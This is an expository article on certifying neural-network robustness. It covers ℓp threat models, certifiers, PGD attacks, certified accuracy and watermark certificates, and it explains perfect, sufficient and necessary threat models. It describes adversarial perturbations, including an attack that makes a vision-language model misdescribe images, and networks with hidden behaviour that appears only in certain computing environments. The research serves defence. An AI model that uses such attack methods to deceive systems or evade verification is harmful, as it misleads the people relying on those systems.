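# Perfect, sufficient and necessary threat models in robustness certification, and how the certified radius is chosen

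## What a robustness certificate promises

In machine learning, a robustness certificate is a proof that some property of a model holds under every change in a stated set. Usually the model is an image classifier, the property is that its answer stays the same, and the set is a ball, meaning every image within a fixed distance of the original. Researchers began working on these proofs after finding that changes too small to see could make an accurate classifier give a wrong answer. A proof covers only the set the researcher chose, so its value depends on that choice as well as on the mathematics.

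### How a small change fools a classifier

The standard example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). They tested GoogLeNet, a classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They moved every pixel value in a photograph of a panda up or down by 0.007, whichever raised the model's error. That is about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, so a person still sees the same panda, but GoogLeNet labelled the new image a gibbon.

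Goodfellow and his co-authors explain adversarial examples by arguing that neural networks behave much like linear models, which multiply each input number by a weight and add up the results. With n inputs and weights of average size m, shifting every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign moves the total by εmn. This change grows with the number of inputs, even if ε stays tiny. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers, so shifts of 0.007 can move the total by about a thousand times the average weight. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out, so adding noise to test images tends to miss the problem.

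Larger models are still vulnerable to small changes in an image. In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) attacked Qwen3-VL, an open-weight model that answers questions about pictures, changing each pixel value by at most 4/255, or 1.6% of the intensity range. They counted an attack as successful only if the model named the attacker's chosen object, confirmed that it was there and denied that the original object was. The attack succeeded on 38.2% of image pairs. In one case, the model described a dog on stone steps as a tabby cat. The researchers had full access to the weights and tuned each change to that one model, so attacking a live service from outside would be harder.

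### Threat models, distances and balls

Anyone claiming that a model resists attack must first specify what the attacker can do. Security researchers call this a threat model, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal might be any wrong label or a particular one. A malware author, for example, wants a malicious program to be classified as benign, not the reverse. The paper recommends assuming that the attacker knows how the whole defence works. Capabilities are the limits on what the attacker can change. Without limits, an attacker could paste a cat over the dog in a photo, and a classifier that then answered "cat" would be right. Certification researchers are mostly concerned with capabilities, and use "threat model" to mean the set of changes the attacker can make.

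To describe such a set they need a measure of how big a change is. Take a grey picture of three pixels, with brightness 100, 150 and 200 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, and let the attacker turn it into 103, 150 and 196. The changes are +3, 0 and −4. Three measures are common:

- ℓ0 distance counts the pixels that changed, here 2.
- ℓ2 distance is ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) length, here √(9 + 0 + 16) = 5.
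- ℓ∞ distance is the largest single change, here 4.

A ball of radius ε contains every picture whose distance from the original is at most ε. The altered picture above is inside the ℓ∞ ball of radius 4 but outside the ℓ2 ball of radius 4. The ℓ∞ "ball" is a cube, since each pixel can change by up to 4 regardless of the others. At its corners, where all three pixels have changed by 4, the ℓ2 distance from the original is about 6.9, and this distance grows with the number of pixels. A radius therefore means little without its norm, the measure of size used to calculate the distance. Researchers also tend to rescale brightness to run from 0 to 1, so a radius of eight brightness steps out of 255 is written as 8/255.

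### Local robustness and how to prove it

Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, give the usual definition of the property that a certificate establishes. A classifier F is ε-locally robust at an input x if

F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

The definition applies to one input at a time and does not require the label to be correct. A classifier that labels everything "dog" is locally robust at every input and every radius. Robustness scores therefore normally count only the images that the model labels correctly.

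Nobody can check the condition image by image. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. In an ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255, each number can take 17 values, or fewer if it starts near either end of the scale. The ball can therefore hold up to 17 to the power of 3,072 images, a number with about 3,780 digits.

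A certifier, or verifier, is a program that tries to determine whether the property holds across the whole ball at once. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) let it return "true", "false" or "unknown". The certifier is sound if the property holds whenever it returns "true". It is complete if it returns "true" whenever the property holds. Soundness or completeness alone is easy to achieve. A program that always returns "unknown" is sound. A program that runs an attack and returns "true" when the attack finds no counterexample is complete, as Szász and colleagues point out, because there is no counterexample to find when the property holds. It is not sound, because the attack may miss a counterexample that does exist.

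A linear classifier with two classes labels x by the sign of w·x + b. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) gives the exact ℓ2 radius as |w·x + b| / ‖w‖, the distance from x to the decision boundary. With w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (3, 4), the score is 9 + 16 − 5 = 20 and the length of w is 5, so the radius is 4. Any move shorter than 4 keeps the label, and a move slightly longer than 4, straight toward the boundary, flips it. The certified radius is the largest radius within which a method can prove that the label stays the same, and here it equals the exact radius.

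Deep networks have no such formula. Complete certification is NP-complete for them, so in practice exact methods struggle with networks of modern size. Many certifiers instead over-estimate the range of outputs the network can produce. Interval bound propagation, one of the simplest methods, replaces each number in the image with a lower and an upper limit and carries these limits through the network layer by layer. The final limits enclose every score that an image in the ball could produce, along with some that no image in the ball could. If the lower limit for the right class is above the upper limit for every other class, the proof is complete.

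The over-estimate can prevent certification even in a toy case. Suppose the input is a single number x between 0 and 2, the score for "dog" is x + 1, and the score for "cat" is x. Dog always wins by exactly 1. But a certifier that tracks the two scores separately finds only that dog's score is between 1 and 3 and cat's is between 0 and 2. These ranges overlap, so it returns "unknown", which makes it incomplete, though still sound.

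Randomized smoothing evaluates a model under many draws of random noise. It gives a weaker guarantee, which holds with a stated probability. According to Mangal and colleagues, public leaderboards usually require that probability to be at least 99.9%.

Even a correct proof can fail on a real computer, because computers round numbers. Jin and colleagues searched just inside the computed radius for inputs that changed the label. They succeeded more than 50% of the time on random linear classifiers and up to 15% of the time on a neural network for handwritten digits. With exact arithmetic, both rates would have been zero. They fix this by tracking the rounding error when computing the radius. Szász and colleagues raise a harder problem, which is that the order and precision of operations vary between machines. They built networks with hidden behaviour that appears only in a particular computing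 environment, and a proof about the idealised network does not cover that behaviour.

### Accuracy under attack and certified accuracy

Proofs are expensive, and the commoner way to measure robustness is to attack the model and see what is left. The usual tool is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard attack. For an ℓ∞ ball each step is

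x_next = Π(x_now + α · sign(∇L)).

Here L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and ∇L shows which direction to move each pixel to raise it. The attack moves every pixel by α in that direction, and the projection Π then moves the picture back into the ball if it has left. For example, the first pixel of the three-pixel picture starts at 100, and the attack uses a step size of 3 and a radius of 4. If brightening that pixel raises the loss, the first step takes the pixel to 103 and the second to 106, which the projection reduces to 104. The attacker repeats these steps many times, often from several random starting points.

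Accuracy under attack is the share of test images that the model still labels correctly after an attack. It is an upper bound on true robust accuracy because, as Mądry and colleagues write, one can never be certain that an attack has found the worst example.

*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) shows how much weak attacks can overstate robust accuracy. The team tested one defence with increasingly strong attacks on 100 CIFAR-10 images, at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. The model got 88.9% right with no attack, 61.8% under AutoAttack, a widely used bundle of four attacks, and 54.0% under PGD with 500 steps. Accuracy fell to 32.6% when the team built the changes on a copy of the model without the component that was hiding useful gradients. Averaging over the defence's built-in randomness gave 27.5%, and more steps with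 a different loss gave 11.3%. An earlier version of the report understated robustness because a bug let the changes grow to ten times the permitted size, and an attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy only if it stays inside the ball.

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model labels correctly and for which a sound certifier proves local robustness. It can underestimate the share that the model labels both correctly and robustly, because a certifier can fail to prove robustness that holds.

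Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 test images correctly. The PGD attack finds a change that causes a misclassification for 35 of the 90, which leaves an accuracy under attack of 55%. A certifier proves robustness for 40, so certified accuracy is 40%. For each of the remaining 15 images, either the attack missed a damaging change or the certifier was too weak to prove robustness. The true robust accuracy is therefore between 40% and 55%. A better attack might lower the upper bound, and a better certifier might raise the lower one. If the two bounds met, we would know the robust accuracy exactly.

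In practice, the width of this bracket depends heavily on how the network was trained. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) compared two networks of the same design on CIFAR-10, again at 8/255. One was trained on attacked images, and the other was also trained to keep its interval bounds tight to make it easier to certify.

| Training | No attack | Under AutoAttack | Certified |
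|---|---|---|---|
| On attacked images | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| For certification | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

The second network's true robust accuracy is known to within less than one percentage point, while the first network's could be almost anything up to 42%. The "about 0%" means that the verifier proved none of the first ten images within its limit of 1,000 seconds, which is no evidence that the network is fragile. The first network may well be the more robust of the two, though nobody has proved it. The second network's ordinary accuracy is also nearly 20 points lower. Such losses are common in certified training. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) reports that the best accuracy from certified training on CIFAR-10 is typically half that of standard training.

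Carlini and colleagues caution that the proofs cover only the test images that someone checked, and that for any other image the certified accuracy is only an estimate. An operator who wants a proof for each new input can run the certifier on it and have the model abstain when the proof fails.

### When the attacker changes the weights

These definitions do not require x to be an image. A network's weights, usually written θ, are also a list of numbers, and someone who has stolen a model can alter them. *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing* (Bansal, Chiang and colleagues, 2022) applies certificates to this case.

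The aim was to protect a model watermark, a hidden behaviour that the owner trains into a model to recognise a copy later. The owner prepares a trigger set of special inputs with preset labels. These might be ordinary photographs with text laid over them, all given one fixed label, or photographs with a fixed pattern of noise, or pictures from an unrelated collection, such as handwritten digits for a network that sorts animals and vehicles. The labels must be ones that an independently built model would be unlikely to give, such as "cat" for pictures of dogs. If a suspect model gives the preset labels far more often than chance, the owner has evidence of theft. With many watermarks, the owner can check this just by sending inputs to the model. A thief who expects the check will try to remove the watermark, typically by training the copy further, while preserving the model's ordinary accuracy.

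In the watermark setting, the trigger images stay fixed and the attacker moves the weights from θ to θ + δ. The ball holds all sets of weights within ℓ2 distance ε of the original. For every model in the ball, the certificate guarantees a minimum trigger-set accuracy (the share of trigger inputs that the model answers as preset), rather than one unchanged label. Bansal and colleagues obtain this minimum by smoothing over the weights, and checking it requires access to the weights. PGD also applies here, with steps in the weights instead of the pixels. Distances between weights are harder to interpret than distances between images, because anyone can see whether an altered image still shows a dog, but the only way to learn whether an altered model still works is to run it.

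In both settings, a sound certificate's guarantee holds throughout its ball, but the proof doesn't show that the ball is the right set to certify. Adding 20 to each pixel of the three-pixel picture gives 120, 170 and 220, which a person sees as the same picture in better light. This brighter picture lies far outside the ℓ∞ ball of radius 4, so a certificate for that ball doesn't cover it. Likewise, a thief's copy of a model may have weights far from the original's and still classify just as well. Enlarging the ball brings in such cases, but eventually it also brings in pictures that a person would label differently and models too damaged to be worth stealing. Bansal and colleagues call the set that a defender would really want to cover the "perfect threat model". A ball can leave out parts of that set while including points outside it.

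## The three sets and what follows from a pass or a failure

The perfect threat model, P, is the set of exactly those altered items that count as similar to the original. For an image classifier, Bansal and colleagues take P to be every modified image that is similar to the original. For a watermark, it is every attacked model whose test accuracy is similar to the original model's. Nobody has a formula for P in either case, so researchers work with sets they can describe.

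A sufficient threat model, S, is a subset of P. Everything in S counts as similar, but S may leave out some similar things. A necessary threat model, N, is a superset of P. It contains everything that counts as similar and may also contain things that are not similar. In symbols, S ⊆ P ⊆ N.

Sufficient and necessary sets are both easy to produce if they need not be useful. The original picture alone is a sufficient set, since every picture is similar to itself, and the set of all possible pictures is a necessary one. It is harder to find a set that is both simple and close to P. For the three-pixel picture with brightness 100, 150 and 200, the ℓ∞ ball of radius 4 is presumably sufficient, because nobody would notice changes that small. It is not a necessary set, because it leaves out the brighter picture 120, 170, 220. A ball that includes the brighter picture needs a radius of at least 20,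 and it then also includes 120, 130, 220, which a person could well see as a different picture because the first two pixels are nearly equal.

### What carries over from one set to another

A model passes on a set if the property holds for every member. It fails if there is at least one counterexample, a member for which the property does not hold. If the property holds for every member of N, it holds for every member of P, because all of those are in N. By the same reasoning it then holds for every member of S:

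pass on N ⇒ pass on P ⇒ pass on S.

Failures carry over in the opposite direction, because a counterexample in S is also in P and in N:

failure on S ⇒ failure on P ⇒ failure on N.

Neither chain can be reversed.

| Set | What a pass proves | What a failure proves |
|---|---|---|
| S (sufficient) | The property holds on S. A similar item outside S may still break it. | The property also fails on P and N. The counterexample is a real attack. |
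| P (perfect) | The property holds for every similar item, including all of S. It may fail on N. | Some similar item breaks the property, so it also fails on N. It may still hold on S. |
| N (necessary) | The property also holds on P and S. | The property fails somewhere in N. The counterexample may be a dissimilar item, so P and S remain undecided. |

Suppose an attacker can only brighten or darken a whole photograph, and people recognise it as the same photograph at any shift from −30 to +60 brightness steps. P is then that range. The largest sufficient ball is every shift of up to 30 in either direction, and the smallest necessary ball is every shift of up to 60. Let these be S and N. Four classifiers illustrate the possible results:

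- One changes its answer at +20. It fails on all three sets.
- One keeps its answer until +45. It passes on S but fails on P and N, so a certificate for S would have missed a real attack.
- One changes its answer only at −40. It passes on S and P and fails on N, though there is nothing wrong with it, since people no longer recognise the photograph at that point either.
- One keeps its answer from −60 to +60. It passes on all three sets.

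No other combination of passes and failures is possible.

In practice, incomplete certifiers prove robustness and attacks find failures, so either a proof that covers N or a successful attack inside S settles whether a model is robust on P. The panda that GoogLeNet labelled a gibbon was a successful attack inside S, so the classifier fails on P regardless of any argument about what counts as similar.

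Certification research mostly proves passes on S, which leave P undecided. Bansal and colleagues explain that most earlier work favours sufficient sets because defending P requires defending S. This requirement follows from the inclusions, but how much a defender gains in practice by meeting it remains open.

A failure on N can still be informative, because people can often check whether the counterexample belongs to P even if nobody can write down P. If it does, the model fails on P as well. Checking a single item can't establish a pass, because a pass concerns every member of the set.

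Carlini and colleagues argue that a defence must state a threat model for its claims to be falsifiable, that is, for some experiment to be able to contradict them. Anyone can measure whether a proposed counterexample is inside S or N, but the attacker and the defender may disagree about whether the altered item is similar enough to be in P, and no calculation will settle that disagreement.

### Why the names seem backwards

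Defending against a sufficient threat model is necessary for security but not sufficient. Defending against a necessary threat model is sufficient, but may be more than security requires.

The adjectives describe membership. Being in S is sufficient for being similar, and being in N is necessary for it. Likewise, being a poodle is sufficient for being a dog, and being a mammal is necessary. A vaccine that works on every poodle may fail on other dogs, while one that works on every mammal works on every dog. Similarly, "we defend against a sufficient threat model" does not mean "our defence is sufficient", because the defence may fail on similar inputs outside S.

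The wording comes from a paper about similarity. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, examined the condition

C: D(x, x̂) ≤ ε,

where x is the original image, x̂ the altered one and D a measure of distance. They call C a necessary condition for perceptual similarity if every x̂ that is perceptually similar to x satisfies it. They call C sufficient if every x̂ that satisfies it is perceptually similar to x. Translated into sets, C is necessary when the ball contains P and sufficient when P contains the ball.

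Their paper also describes what goes wrong when either condition fails. If similar images lie outside the ball, an attacker who searches only the ball will miss some stealthy attacks, and a defender who trains only against attacks within the ball may be exposed to them. If dissimilar images lie inside the ball, the attacker may produce images that people also interpret differently, and which therefore fool nobody. The defender then faces an extremely difficult problem and may train the network to disagree with people. Sharif and colleagues concluded, partly from their own user studies, that closeness under the ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms is neither necessary nor sufficient for perceptual similarity.

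They never use the phrase "perfect threat model". The names for the three sets come from Bansal and colleagues, who credit the definition of a perfect threat model to "Sharif et al., 2018". But their reference list gives a different paper by the same first author, under its earlier title, *Adversarial Generative Nets*. That paper, now titled *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2018), describes how to train a network to design eyeglass frames that fool face-recognition systems.

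The face-recognition paper uses none of the three terms. Its section on the threat model covers only the attacker's goals and access. The attacker knows the trained network, cannot tamper with its training and can alter only its inputs. The paper's closest idea to a perfect set is inconspicuousness, which the researchers could not express mathematically, so they trained their generator on pictures of real glasses instead. The citation was probably meant for the paper on norms, whose definitions match. If so, the concepts come from Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, and the names from Bansal and colleagues.

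### The same logic in program verification

People who verify ordinary software also replace a set they cannot handle exactly with a larger or smaller one. For example, a program might take a whole number x from 0 to 10, compute y = 2x and divide 100 by y − 7. The possible values of y are the even numbers from 0 to 20. A simple analyser might track only the lower and upper limits, and so include every whole number from 0 to 20. This over-approximation contains 7, where the program would divide by zero, so the analyser raises an alarm, which is false because y is never odd. If the program divided by y − 25 instead, the analyser would find no possible error, and the program would be safe.

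Testing is an under-approximation. Suppose we run the program only for x from 0 to 3, which gives y the values 0, 2, 4 and 6. If the program divided by y − 4, the test at x = 2 would crash and reveal a real bug. If it divided by y − 8, every test would pass, but the bug at x = 4 would remain. A pass on the larger set carries over to the true set, as with N, and so does a failure on the smaller set, as with S.

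Interval bound propagation over-approximates the range of outputs for a given ball of inputs, but it does not enlarge the ball. If the ball is only a sufficient threat model, the result is therefore a sound proof about an under-approximation of P.

The text of the program determines which values y can take, so the analyst can prove that the range from 0 to 20 contains them all. But P depends on human judgement, or on how much lost accuracy a thief would accept, so it is much harder to prove that a proposed N contains all of P. False alarms also do more harm with a classifier. A programmer can look at a false alarm and dismiss it, but a defender who trains a classifier to pass on N also changes its answers on the dissimilar items.

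### The largest ball inside P and the smallest ball around it

Since most certificates cover balls, it helps to know which balls are sufficient and which are necessary. For a given original and a given norm, two radii decide this:

- r_in is the radius of the largest ball around the original that lies inside P.
- r_out is the radius of the smallest ball around the original that contains P.

Leaving aside points exactly on the boundary, r_in is the distance to the nearest dissimilar item, and r_out is the distance to the farthest similar one. In the brightness example, r_in was 30 and r_out was 60. A ball of radius r_in or less is sufficient, and a ball of radius r_out or more is necessary. A ball with a radius between the two is neither, because it includes a dissimilar item and leaves out a similar one. The two radii are equal only when P is a ball in the chosen norm.

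For photographs, r_out can be very large. Sharif and colleagues show two 32 by 32 pixel pictures, a dog and a horse, that other researchers had rotated and shifted slightly. People still see the same animals, but a network labelled the dog a cat and the horse a truck. With pixel values from 0 to 1, each altered picture is at least 15.83 from its original in ℓ2 distance (the maximum is 55.43) and at least 0.87 in ℓ∞ distance (the maximum is 1). Any necessary ℓ∞ ball around either original must therefore have a radius of at least 0.87.

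An idealised P makes the geometry easier to see. Let z be the change from the original, a list of d numbers, and suppose that people tolerate a change of up to 1 in the first direction and up to 3 in each of the other d − 1 directions:

P = all z with z₁² + (z₂² + … + z_d²)/9 ≤ 1.

P is an ellipsoid, which in two dimensions is an ellipse three times as long as it is wide. The ball of radius 1 lies inside P, because dividing some of the squares by 9 cannot increase their sum. No larger ball does, because a step slightly longer than 1 in the first direction leaves P. The ball of radius 3 contains P, because the squared length of z is at most nine times the left-hand side, which is at most 1. No smaller ball does, because P includes a step of length 3 in the second direction. So r_in = 1 and r_out = 3.

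A ball of radius 2 is neither sufficient nor necessary. It includes a step of 1.5 in the first direction, which is outside P, and leaves out a step of 2.5 in the second, which is inside. In two dimensions the areas are:

| Radius | Share of P inside the ball | Share of the ball outside P | Kind of ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 0% | Sufficient |
| 2 | 76% | 43% | Neither |
| 3 | 100% | 67% | Necessary |

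A certificate for radius 2 would cover more than twice as much of P as one for radius 1, but almost half of the items in the radius-2 ball would be outside P, where nobody had a reason to want the guarantee. If an attack succeeded inside that ball, we would need to check whether its counterexample was in P.

The inner ball fills a much smaller fraction of P as the number of dimensions, d, grows. The volume of an ellipsoid is proportional to the product of its half-lengths, which is 1 × 3^(d−1) for P and 1 for the inner ball, so the ball fills 3^−(d−1) of P. That is a third for d = 2, a ninth for d = 3 and 1/19,683 for d = 10. For d = 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, it is about one part in 10^1465.

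The outer ball fits better in this example, since P fills a third of it regardless of the number of dimensions. If people instead tolerate 3 in one direction and 1 in all the others, the inner ball fits better. It then fills a third of P regardless of the number of dimensions, while the share of the outer ball that P fills shrinks toward zero as that number grows. The two radii are 1 and 3 in both cases, so they do not determine how well either ball fits.

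Volume is also a poor guide to security because an attacker doesn't pick a point of P at random. The inner ball might cover most real attacks, despite its tiny share of the volume, if those attacks used small changes, but almost none if they used the long directions of P.

A defender can also combine sets. The union of several sufficient sets is still sufficient, and it covers at least as much of P as any one of them. The intersection of several necessary sets is still necessary, and it usually includes less outside P. In the ellipse example, both the disc of radius 3 and the strip |z₁| ≤ 1 contain P. P fills a third of the disc, but about 80% of the intersection of the disc and the strip.

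Sharif and colleagues point out that combining flawed sets is less reliable. An intersection cannot restore a similar item that one of the sets leaves out, and a union keeps any dissimilar item that one of them includes. Even if a set of slight rotations and a set of slight pixel changes are each sufficient, their union does not cover both changes applied to the same picture, so an attacker who combines them may produce a picture that is still similar but lies outside the union.

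The defender could also replace the ball with a better-shaped set. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) defines a threat model as a threat function, which assigns a size to each change to each input, and a threshold, which is the largest size allowed. If the threat function is ordinary length, the set is a ball. In the ellipsoid example, the threat function √(z₁² + (z₂² + … + z_d²)/9) with a threshold of 1 gives exactly P. This works because the example states how much change people tolerate in each direction. Nobody knows this for real photographs.

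### When the demand itself is wrong

A certificate for one radius implies a certificate for every smaller radius in the same norm, so a larger certified radius is always the logically stronger statement. This holds even beyond r_in and r_out, but the stronger statement may not be desirable there.

Suppose x is a handwritten 3, and a clear handwritten 8 lies at distance 5 from it. If a classifier labels x correctly and has a certified radius of 6 there, it must also label the 8 as a 3. The certificate is valid, and it proves that the classifier mislabels the 8. A classifier that labels everything "dog" is the extreme case, since it passes on every necessary set for every picture of a dog.

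Robust accuracy, the usual score, does not reveal this problem. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* defines it as the probability that a classifier gives every permitted alteration of an input the correct label of the unaltered input. If the correct label changes within the permitted set, a classifier that correctly changes its prediction scores lower. The paper therefore describes robust accuracy as a measure of stability rather than correctness, and warns that requiring more stability than necessary can lead to incorrect predictions.

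For images in the ℓ∞ norm, certifying a necessary ball around each picture can be impossible in principle. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a plain mid-grey square is within 0.5 of every picture. The necessary balls around the dog and the horse have radii of at least 0.87, so both contain the grey square. A classifier that labelled the two originals correctly and passed on both balls would have to label the grey square both "dog" and "horse".

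A picture can leave P without its correct label changing. A photograph of the same dog in another pose may look quite different from the original and still deserve the label "dog". Keeping the label does no harm for such pictures, but similarity is no longer a reason to require it. Sharif and colleagues avoid this distinction in their experiments by treating two pictures as similar when people give them the same label.

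With watermarks, by contrast, the altered models outside P no longer work well, and the certificate requires them to keep giving the preset answers on the trigger set. This requirement is pointless rather than wrong, because a ruined model that still carries the watermark misleads nobody. It may still do harm, since Bansal and colleagues found that training for larger certificates lowered the model's ordinary accuracy.

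For watermarks, P itself can be too broad. If P contained every set of weights that gives similar test accuracy, it would include models of the same design that other people had trained honestly. Those models should fail the trigger test, but if a watermark survived everywhere in P, they would pass it and look stolen. Bansal and colleagues restrict P to "attacked models", which excludes honest ones by their history, but a thief could reach similar weights by training a new model from scratch. In one series of removal tests, they limit the attacker to an hour, roughly the time needed to train such a model from scratch, because an attacker with more time would do better to train one. A workable P for watermarks would therefore have to account for the attacker's effort as well as the model's accuracy. A ball in weight space can reflect effort only indirectly, to the extent that moving the weights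 further takes more training.

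## Why the perfect threat model cannot be written down, and the closest substitutes

Bansal and colleagues give two reasons why researchers usually cannot specify P. With images, nobody has an oracle for human similarity, meaning a procedure that takes any two pictures and returns the answer a person would give, so testing even one altered picture takes a person. With watermarks, anyone can test one altered model by measuring its test accuracy, but nobody can easily write down constraints on the weights that pick out all models of similar accuracy.

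### Testing one item does not describe the set

To measure a CIFAR-10 model's test accuracy, the owner runs it on 10,000 test images and counts the right answers. With an agreed tolerance, say a loss of at most five percentage points, P even has a one-line definition:

P = all θ′ with accuracy(θ′) ≥ accuracy(θ) − 5 points.

But this line only lets us test one set of weights at a time. It doesn't show where in weight space the passing models lie, which certification requires because the proof must cover all of them at once.

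A toy network with two weights, a and b, turns an input x into a·b·x. Suppose it works well enough when its output is within 10% of x. Then P is every pair with a·b between 0.9 and 1.1. P contains (1, 1), (−1, −1) and (100, 0.01), but not (0, 0), which is halfway between the first two and makes the network output zero for every input. On a graph, P is two thin curved strips that run off to infinity. We can see this only because the network is small enough to multiply out. ResNet-18, the network that Bansal and colleagues watermark, has about 11 million weights, and its accuracy depends on them through every layer and every test image.

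Testing more models does not solve this, because a finite number of tests leaves most of any region unchecked. Proving that a region of weights lies inside P requires showing that accuracy stays high throughout the region, which amounts to another robustness certificate. Proving that a region contains P requires showing that accuracy is too low everywhere outside it, and the space outside is unbounded.

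With images, even the single test is slow and noisy. Sharif and colleagues recruited 399 people to label 25 pictures each, which gave about 10,000 answers. A single ℓ∞ ball around one photograph holds far more pictures. People also make mistakes. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, showed participants two pictures for one second each and asked whether they were the same. Participants called 4.1% of the identical pairs "different".

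An oracle would make a picture as easy to test as a model is now, but P would still lack a description that a proof could use unless the oracle were a formula simple enough to analyse.

### What "similar" means

The word "similar" is also ambiguous. Sharif and colleagues point out that two pictures may be similar because both contain the colour blue, or because nobody can tell them apart. They believe that most researchers who study adversarial examples mean visual similarity without saying so. Because of this ambiguity, they had separate groups of participants label the original and the altered picture instead of asking how similar the two were. If the groups disagreed, the pictures were definitely dissimilar, and if they agreed, the pictures were probably similar. The researchers acknowledge that this would be the wrong test for a disguise at an airport, where it matters whether a guard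 notices anything odd.

An allowed change can mean at least three things: people give the original and changed pictures the same label, people cannot tell them apart, or people see nothing suspicious in the changed one. A stop sign with a sticker has the same label as a clean one, but anyone can tell the two apart. A clean photograph of a different road sign arouses no suspicion, though its label is different. Laidlaw and colleagues separate two of these meanings. Their "perceptual" threat model contains only changes that people cannot see. Their "unrestricted" model contains any picture that a classifier and a person label differently, so it can also include a photograph with a conspicuous patch.

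What an attacker has to preserve depends on the attack. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, sort attackers into five categories:

| Category | What the attacker may submit | Fixed original? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable | A change that no person can detect | Yes | No compelling one found |
| Content-preserving | Any change that keeps the content | Yes | Illegal stream of a boxing match |
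| Non-suspicious | Anything that looks real | No | Disguise that gets past cameras and guards |
| Content-constrained | Anything that carries a required payload | No | Spam, malware |
| Unconstrained | Anything | No | Unlocking a stolen phone |

A ball has no natural centre when there is no fixed original. A spammer can draw an image from scratch to get past a filter, so the image's distance from any earlier one is irrelevant. A stolen model resembles malware because it must keep working and human perception plays no part, but the thief, unlike a malware author, starts from a known original.

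P also depends on the viewer. In the boxing example, the viewers are on the attacker's side and will accept odd cropping, an added border or a film of a television screen, as long as they can follow the fight. P then contains everything they are willing to watch, which is far more than any small ball contains.

In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attacker would need an undetectable change, and they found no compelling case. Subtlety often helps an attacker, for example by delaying detection, but an attacker who cannot make a subtle change may succeed with a visible one. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Even "indistinguishable" does not define a single set of changes, because people notice more differences when they have more time and a reason to look. The one-second display time that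 Laidlaw and colleagues chose is therefore part of their definition of "similar".

A correct classifier also cannot keep its label throughout P for every picture. Suppose a thousand pictures turn a handwritten 3 into an 8 by steps too small to see. If the classifier had to keep its label throughout P for each of them, it would have to call the 8 a 3. The requirement can therefore apply only around selected pictures, and those with different labels must be far enough apart that their sets do not overlap. Mangal and colleagues make this assumption for ℓp balls in their account of what certification guarantees, where natural inputs with different labels lie at least 2ε apart.

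### Structural similarity

Researchers have no description of P, so they substitute a similarity measure and a threshold. The substitutes below are all for images. For weights, noise of a different size in each layer would give an ellipsoid instead of a ball.

A threshold on a measure can reproduce P around a given picture only if the measure ranks every similar picture ahead of every dissimilar one. The structural similarity index (SSIM) is a standard formula that compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small patches of two pictures. Its values run from −1 to 1, and identical pictures score 1. For a threshold t, SSIM defines the set of all pictures that score at least t against the original.

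Sharif and colleagues computed similarity scores for pairs of images. A slightly rotated and shifted horse that a network labelled a truck scores only 0.36 against its original. Two pictures of different animals score 0.89, and a portrait scores 0.95 against a version with another person's face swapped in. No single threshold can admit the horse and exclude the swapped face, because the first requires a threshold of 0.36 or lower and the second requires one above 0.95.

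These scores come from different originals, and each original could have its own threshold. Sharif and colleagues consider this option for distance measures in general, and note that it would need either an automatic way to choose the thresholds or a person to check every picture. It would not be enough for SSIM, because a picture of a different subject can score higher than a noisy copy of the original. When the researchers added random noise to the animal picture and the portrait, the noisy copies scored 0.77 and 0.87 against their originals, lower than the different animal and the different face did. Any threshold that admits the noisy copy therefore also admits the wrong subject.

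A few hand-picked examples are enough to refute both inclusions, though they cannot establish how often SSIM goes wrong. At a threshold of 0.8, for instance, the set leaves out the noisy animal and includes the other animal, so it is neither sufficient nor necessary.

### A neural network as the judge

Laidlaw and colleagues use a neural network to measure similarity. They start from an ideal quantity, the true perceptual distance, which is how different two pictures look to people, and approximate it with a measure called LPIPS. The calculation feeds each picture to an image classifier and collects the activations, the numbers that the network computes at its intermediate layers. After rescaling, these form one long list φ(x). The distance between two pictures is the ordinary length of the difference between their lists:

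d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂.

The "neural perceptual threat model" contains every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε. This set is a ball in the space of activations, so it can have a complicated shape in pixel space. The classifier used to compute d is usually AlexNet, an early image network whose distances agreed best with people's answers.

To compare bounds across attacks, the team collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs, each a photograph and either an attacked or an identical copy. They used seven kinds of attack at three strengths. An attack's average LPIPS distance correlated at 0.94 with the share of its pairs that participants called "different". This correlation is strong, but it is based on averages over whole kinds of attack, so it is weaker evidence about a single picture that an attacker chose because LPIPS is inaccurate for it.

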